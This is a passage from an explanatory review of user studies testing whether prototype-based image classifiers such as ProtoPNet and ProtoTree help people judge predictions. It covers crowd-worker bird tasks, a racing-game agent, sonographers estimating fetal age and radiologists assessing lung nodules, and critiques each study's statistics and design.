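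The same may be true of ProtoPNet's 54.5 per cent. A worker who picks the species with the closest-looking matches does roughly what the network does and will tend to repeat its mistakes. The distinction task included no photographs that ProtoPNet had mislabelled, so the result is not evidence that people can use its prototypes to find the right species when the network is wrong.

Workers did only a small part of ProtoTree's task. The full tree had 511 decision nodes and paths of up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed workers the network's decisions up to the last two nodes and asked them to judge whether the prototype at each of those was present in the photograph. These two yes-or-no judgements led to one of four classes. If workers judged each prototype correctly 58 per cent of the time, they would get both right 34 per cent of the time,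 which is close to the observed result. At that rate, they would get ten judgements in a row right less than once in 200 tries.

The workers understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example correctly. They struggled instead to decide whether the photograph contained the part shown in the prototype.

### Ratings of the same matches

Kim and colleagues also asked workers to rate how similar each prototype looked to the matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument that image regions can be close in latent space without looking similar to a person.

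The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, for which a negative value would indicate agreement. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant. The reported significance levels would fit a test on only ten points, perhaps one for each prototype position, and a test that small could easily fail to detect a moderate relationship.

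After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical details from ProtoPNet's display and showed mainly the matched pictures. This spared workers a lot of numbers but hid which matches most affected the decision. Workers might have done better or worse with the full display. Even the simplified ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM.

At the end, workers said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had used. On average, they wanted it to be at least 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent for high-risk uses, such as driving. People seem willing to give up accuracy for explanations even when the explanations do little to help them find errors. The workers' average rating of their own understanding fell slightly, from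 3.8 to 3.5, after they saw their scores.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up differs greatly from real use, and they recommend testing people who know the subject. Other researchers have since done this with sonographers estimating fetal age.

### Recognising a part

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype networks, both on a single set of photographs. It relied on rating scales, which people use in different ways. Its rectangles could cover much more than the region a prototype responded to. It also grouped prototypes by class and hid their scores, whereas many of these networks weigh the scores of all prototypes together. The objection about rating scales applies to the agreement task and the similarity ratings, but not to the distinction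 task, in which workers chose one of four options.

Davoodi and colleagues designed three experiments using photographs of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They compared six part-prototype networks, including Deformable ProtoPNet, in which the pieces of a prototype can move relative to one another, and SPARROW, which adds training penalties to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. They outlined the most active region instead of drawing the usual rectangle. Only crowd workers who made no mistakes on a qualifying test could take part.

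The first experiment tested whether people could make sense of the prototypes alone. Workers saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one whose marked region showed only an identifying part of the animal or car. In one version they could also answer "both" or "none". The second experiment used the same format, but workers judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. The table gives the percentages of prototypes and matches that workers accepted when they could answer "both" or "none".

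| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

Workers can recognise a prototype easily and still reject its matches. They found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes clear but accepted fewer than half of its matches. Davoodi and colleagues also tested ACE, which groups similar pieces of images without classifying anything. Workers accepted 30.6 per cent of its pairs, so the networks' matches were at best moderately better than ACE's.

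These percentages may be too low, because a worker who found both matches acceptable but one clearly better might have chosen only the better one. Workers accepted between 31 and 49 per cent of ProtoPNet's matches, depending on which other method's match appeared beside them. Some of this variation is probably chance, but a judgement of whether two regions show the same thing shouldn't depend on the other match shown.

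*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* describes a simpler test, inspired by the game *Guess Who?*, in which 15 people looked at prototypes and guessed which of ten everyday classes they came from. They were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree. ProtoTree did worse because the prototypes near the top of a tree serve many classes. On the path to "snowmobile", for example, the prototypes suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. Davoodi and colleagues' workers accepted ProtoTree's prototypes at a high rate, but they judged each prototype as a part of its own source image, and a prototype can be a clear part of an image while being a poor clue to the class.

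The same participants considered only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. One recognisable picture of a snowmobile is enough to guess the class, whatever the other nine prototypes show, so the 98 per cent figure is compatible with many poor prototypes. It also doesn't measure whether people understand how the model labels a new photograph.

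In the latest comparison, from October 2026, people had to find where a model would match a prototype. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adds prototypes to an existing image network without retraining it or using class labels. The method assigns every patch to exactly one prototype and uses at most 16 of its 1,024 prototypes in any image. The study compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, which takes its visual concepts from a network trained on images and text.

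For each prototype, the 120 participants saw the patches that matched it best and a new photograph with four marked regions. They had to pick the region where the model had located the prototype, or answer "None of the above". Guessing among the four regions would be right at most 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The mixed collection, PartImageNet, contains many kinds of animals and objects.

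| Method | Birds | Cars | Mixed collection | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| PIP-Net | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 | 60.1 |
| CFM | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 51.5 |

DisParQ did much better than PIP-Net on the mixed collection, but the difference on birds was not statistically significant. The test included only prototypes that were among the four most important for the prediction on their photograph, so people might find weaker matches harder to locate.

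This task is harder than judging whether two patches look alike, because the correct answer depends on what the model did. Participants' opinions were again an imperfect guide to their performance. On the mixed collection, they rated all three methods similarly low for how consistently each prototype showed the same feature, even though they located DisParQ's prototypes 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. Participants did not have to predict the label or notice a mistake.

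### Predicting the label

In their third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues asked workers to predict which class a network had chosen. Workers saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores, the regions they matched, and each score as a percentage of the highest one. Each prototype had a number identifying its class. Workers correctly predicted the network's choice for 96.0 per cent of the photographs with ProtoPNet, 92.9 with TesNet, 89.9 with Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.4 with SPARROW and 48.8 with ProtoPool.

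Workers may have achieved most of this without comparing any pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 12, including those with the highest scores, 12 is the obvious answer even if every photograph is blank. The instructions also explained that the network chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. The experiment shows that people can apply this rule when they have the scores and class numbers. To find out whether the pictures contribute anything, one would have to repeat it without them.

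ProtoPool scored low because several classes can share one of its prototypes. The display therefore listed three class numbers for each prototype, and there was often no clear winner. The test was also easier than ordinary use of the network would be, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs whose label stayed the same when the network kept just its ten highest-scoring prototypes. For birds, ProtoPool's label stayed the same on only 12 per cent of photographs, and even when it kept 100 of its 202 prototypes the figure was 39 per cent.

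People do much worse when they have to infer the label from pictures alone. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, workers who saw ProtoPNet's explanations did barely better than guessing. *EPIC* (2025), which presents a method for explaining already trained networks with image patches, reports a similar test in which people chose between two classes and did better than chance. In the user study for *Tree Space Prototypes*, prototypes also helped people predict the output of tree ensembles.

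While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on the seven groups of animals with one prototype for each group. It classified about 88 per cent of the photographs correctly, even though the matched regions looked very little like the prototypes. This is possible because the right prototype only has to match better than the others, as with the eleven-centimetre tile.

This makes it harder to choose the number of prototypes. Seven prototypes are easy to look through, and someone who knew their scores could predict every label, but the pictures would do little to explain why a photograph matched one prototype better than another. Davoodi and colleagues therefore recommend judging the similarity of the matches separately, even when a model has few prototypes, and looking at several top matches together.

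### Detecting an error

Examples have helped people judge predictions most when they were whole training photographs rather than patches. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured the accuracy of teams in which people decided whether an image network's labels were right. Some people saw only the network's confidence in its label, some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images.

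Teams using confidence scores and heat maps were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the network alone on everyday objects, but less accurate than the network on dog breeds. Teams that saw the three similar images did best on dog breeds, ahead of both the heat-map teams and the network. Similar images were also among the most effective aids for photographs altered to fool the network.

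A search found the nearest images after the network had made its prediction, so they are a post-hoc explanation. They may have helped people by showing what a breed looks like, even if they had no connection with the network's reasoning. A comparison with randomly chosen photographs of the predicted breed could test this. If the random photographs worked equally well, the nearest images would still help people check labels, but as reference pictures rather than explanations of the decision.

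Results for patches have remained closer to HIVE's. In the first user study in *EPIC*, participants recognised correct predictions significantly more often than chance, for both everyday objects and birds, but had trouble recognising incorrect ones. *EPIC* notes that this fits earlier findings for other kinds of explanation.

### A racing car on unfamiliar roads

Prototypes have also helped people anticipate failures in a computer game where a trained program drives a racing car. In 2023, Kenny and colleagues introduced the prototype-wrapper network, which replaces the last step of a trained driving program. The program turns the current view of the road into latent features. The wrapper compares these with the features of real situations that people have chosen as prototypes for actions such as accelerating, braking and turning. It uses the same similarity score as ProtoPNet and combines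 the scores with weights that people have set by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026) report in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the 2023 study found such prototypes helped users predict both successes and failures.

In a March 2026 paper, Vamshi and Yang choose the prototypes automatically. Their program learns one point for each action, placed so that situations with the same action lie close together, and then replaces that point with the nearest recorded situation. The wrapped program drove as well as the original, with an average reward of 220.9 compared with 219.6.

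They then showed 20 scenes to two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes, and the other was told that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in ten scenes from the standard game and failed in ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

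The groups gave similar ratings to the standard scenes. In the modified scenes, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the ratings of the group with prototypes were closer to what happened. Vamshi and Yang give no average ratings or significance test for this difference. The reference to millions of simulations may also have made the car sound more reliable to the group without prototypes.

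Every safe scene came from the familiar game and every failure from the modified one, so participants could do well by rating anything unusual as unsafe. The prototypes showed normal roads, which would make a red obstacle stand out. Noticing that a scene is unlike the prototypes helps people anticipate failure, but it doesn't require knowing how the car chooses its actions. Adding unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely, and familiar ones where it crashed, would show whether people could predict the car's behaviour or had only learned to distrust new surroundings.

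## Sonographers estimating fetal age with and without prototypes

Sonographers are experts in the images they judge, unlike most crowd workers asked to tell sparrows apart. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prototypes helped nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimate a fetus's age from an image of its head. Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the same estimate with prototypes and heat maps in the third.

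Seeing the model's estimate reduced the sonographers' mean error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the prototypes reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so on average the sonographers would have done better by always copying its estimate.

### From bird species to weeks of pregnancy

The model was a ProtoPNet, which chooses between classes, but age is continuous. Nicolson and colleagues therefore divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 bins, most of them about two weeks wide, and trained the network to choose one. Its answer is a range such as "18–20 weeks". Even if the network always chose the correct bin, the midpoint of a 14-day bin would be wrong by 3.5 days on average, assuming ages are evenly spread within the bin.

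Neighbouring bins are much more alike than two bird species, since a head at the end of one bin looks almost the same as a head at the start of the next. Nicolson and colleagues explain in their supplement that they dropped ProtoPNet's separation cost and let each prototype support several bins. The network started with 65 prototypes. The program then set all final weights below 0.25 to zero, removed prototypes that had no weights left, and retuned the rest, which left 34 prototypes.

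Participants saw the four prototypes that contributed most to the chosen bin. Each row of the display showed a training image and the new image, with a heat map and a box marking the matching region in each. After pruning, the four prototypes supplied 78.5 per cent of the bin's score on average, compared with 43.1 per cent before. But the display left out the other bins' scores, so a sonographer couldn't see why the model scored 18–20 weeks higher than 20–22.

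Sharing prototypes may have caused some confusion. According to the instructions, the marked regions looked alike and the fetus was therefore in the stated age range, but a shared prototype can come from a fetus of a different age. One participant was puzzled that some explanations seemed to refer to a completely different stage of pregnancy.

Other models estimate age more accurately. Benson, Walton and colleagues report in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images* that their model's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 days between weeks 14 and 18 and 2.8 days between weeks 18 and 24. The comparison is rough because the sonographers' images also covered the later weeks of pregnancy and happened to be harder than most in the collection they came from.

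### Confidence, trust and comfort

| Measure | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Confidence rose slightly at each stage. Nicolson and colleagues report both increases as significant. Their test must have treated all 650 ratings per stage as independent, because a test on ten pairs of averages could not give a p-value as low as the one they report for the first increase. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. People may also feel surer simply because they are doing the task for the third time.

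Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, but neither this change nor the fall shown in the table was significant.

Participants also became less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to estimate fetal age in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 on a five-point scale (p = 0.046). The article says they gave the higher rating at the start of the study, but the supplement lists ratings with the same average after the second stage. If the supplement is right, the fall came after they saw the prototypes, but if the article is right, seeing the model's estimates could also have caused it. In the supplement's figures, comfort fell from 4.50 to 3.00 among the four people who found the explanations helpful and from 4.17 to 3.83 among the other six. Some people may have found the prototypes helpful because they revealed the model's weaknesses,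 but four people are too few to tell.

### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the influence that advice has on what people do. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she changes her answer to 213. The weight she gave the model's estimate is (200 − 213)/(200 − 220) = 0.65. It would be 0 if she had kept her answer and 1 if she had adopted the model's. The average weight was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with prototypes, but the difference was not significant.

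A high weight is undesirable when the model is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore check whether the model's estimate or the person's first estimate was closer to the true age. Reliance is appropriate if the person moves towards a more accurate model, or doesn't move towards a less accurate one. Not moving towards a more accurate model is under-reliance, and moving towards a less accurate one is over-reliance. If the true age in the example is 215 days, the model's estimate is closer, so moving to 213 is appropriate and staying at 200 would be under-reliance. If the true age is 205 days, the sonographer's first estimate was closer, so moving to 213 is over-reliance.

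Participants relied on the model appropriately in 65.8 per cent of judgements when they saw only its estimate and in 69.2 per cent when they also saw prototypes (p = 0.3). With prototypes, the article reports that under-reliance (trusting themselves too much) was about 1.9 times as common as over-reliance (trusting the model too much). This implies that roughly 20 per cent of all judgements were under-reliance and 11 per cent were over-reliance.

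This measure judges a move by whether the model was more accurate than the sonographer's first estimate, not by whether the answer improved. If the true age is 207 days, the first estimate is off by 7 days and the model's by 13. Moving to 207 would count as over-reliance, even though it is the right answer. The measure also counts some changes that happen by chance, because someone who ignored the model would still give slightly different answers on a second look, some of them closer to the model's. It would help to know the score for always moving towards the model, which might well be higher than 69 per cent because the model was usually much more accurate than the participants.

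### Who did better and who did worse

Six participants' errors were 0.2 to 7.1 days smaller with prototypes than with the estimate alone, and four participants' errors were 0.4 to 4.6 days larger. Some of these changes reflect how closely people followed the model. One participant's answers were within the model's range for 49 per cent of images in the second stage and 98 per cent in the third, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and so stopped revealing its predictions.

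When a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will reduce their errors, even an uninformative picture. A smaller error therefore doesn't by itself show that someone learned from the prototypes. Better evidence of learning comes from a participant who agreed with the model on only 29 per cent of images, then 37 per cent, but whose estimates also improved by 7.1 days. This person wrote that the display showed where to look, although it was sometimes "completely off".

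People who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more. The correlation between the helpfulness rating and the change in error was −0.74, where a negative change means a smaller error. Unlike the people who sorted recipes, these participants seem to have had some sense of whether the prototypes were helping them. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so a hospital couldn't use them to decide who should see prototypes.

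Nothing measured beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. However, with ten people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. The correlation for years of experience was −0.37, which could reflect a real advantage for experienced staff or chance. Sceptics may also have benefited more. After the second stage, the four people who later found the explanations helpful rated the model's accuracy at 3.25 on average, compared with 4.17 for the others (p = 0.067).

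Several comments describe a mismatch between the explanations and how sonographers work. Sonographers normally take measurements such as head circumference and look up the age on a growth chart, and none of those in the study had used heat maps to analyse images before. One participant found that the boxes often seemed unrelated to the test image, marking the back of the skull in some cases and the forehead in others. Some boxes covered an area so distorted by echoes that this participant said nobody could analyse it by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". The network may have found something there that people can't see, or the display may have marked the wrong place, as ProtoPNet's heat maps sometimes do.

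### What a difference of 1.4 days can show

Everyone went through the stages in the same order with the same images, and nobody repeated the second stage without prototypes. Practice alone could explain the 1.4-day improvement, or it could have hidden some harm from the prototypes. It is also unclear how much of each person's change was due to the prototypes. Showing half the participants the estimate again, without prototypes, would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the prototypes.

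The number of participants is a more serious limit. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, had planned to recruit 30 sonographers after a pilot with one clinician. In the pilot, the estimate reduced the error from 23.3 to 9.2 days, and explanations reduced it by another 0.8 days.

For the main study, Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages with a test designed for separate groups, although the same ten people took part in each stage. The p-value was 0.6, so a difference at least this large would be quite common if the prototypes had no effect. The test would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if the true improvement was about seven days. Participants could have improved by only 6.3 days by simply copying the model, so the test was unlikely to detect any realistic benefit.

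Comparing each participant with themselves is more precise, and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. Prototypes are therefore unlikely to have helped as much as the estimate itself, which reduced the error by 7.8 days. But the results are compatible with an improvement of four days, about half as much, and also with a small harm.

The task also limits how far the study's results apply to ordinary practice. Sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye, so the participants had good reason to defer to the model. In a task they perform every day, they might rely more on their own judgement and notice a bad match more quickly.

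### Radiologists and other clinicians

Many studies of prototypes collect only clinicians' opinions. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist found ProtoPNet's explanations satisfying for 50 per cent of the breast masses it classified as benign and convincing for 89 per cent of those it classified as malignant. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated prototypes for another type of breast scan. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts questions from Davoodi and colleagues about whether heart recordings are good examples of a diagnosis and convincing matches. Such ratings can identify poor prototypes, but they don't measure whether prototypes help people make better diagnoses.

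Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 evaluations by clinicians, most with ten participants or fewer. They classified only two as studies of ProtoPNet-style explanations. They concluded that explanations based on examples look more promising than heat maps, but mainly from studies of other kinds of example, such as similar past cases and images altered to change the model's answer. One study in the review closely parallels the sonographers' results. When 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans, a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5 per cent, not a significant further gain.

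Explanations can have opposite effects when the model is right and when it is wrong, and an average over both cases can hide this. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects by asking six radiologists to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. The model scores features that radiologists already use, such as how sharp a nodule's edge is, and shows a prototype for each feature. The radiologists saw only the prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the rest. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the nodules.

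When the model was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they did worse with both than with the prediction alone, while scores without prototypes made little difference. Their confidence in the wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more explanation. The evidence is limited because each type of display used different nodules, and some sets may have been harder than others. The radiologists also saw a single flat image of each nodule rather than the full scan, which may have made them easier to influence.

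Nicolson and colleagues suggest designing explanations that better fit clinicians' reasoning. That might have helped the sonographers who found the prototypes confusing. But the radiologists said the lung model's explanations matched their criteria, and those explanations seem to have made its mistakes more convincing. A test of better-matched prototypes would therefore need to include enough wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians accept them.
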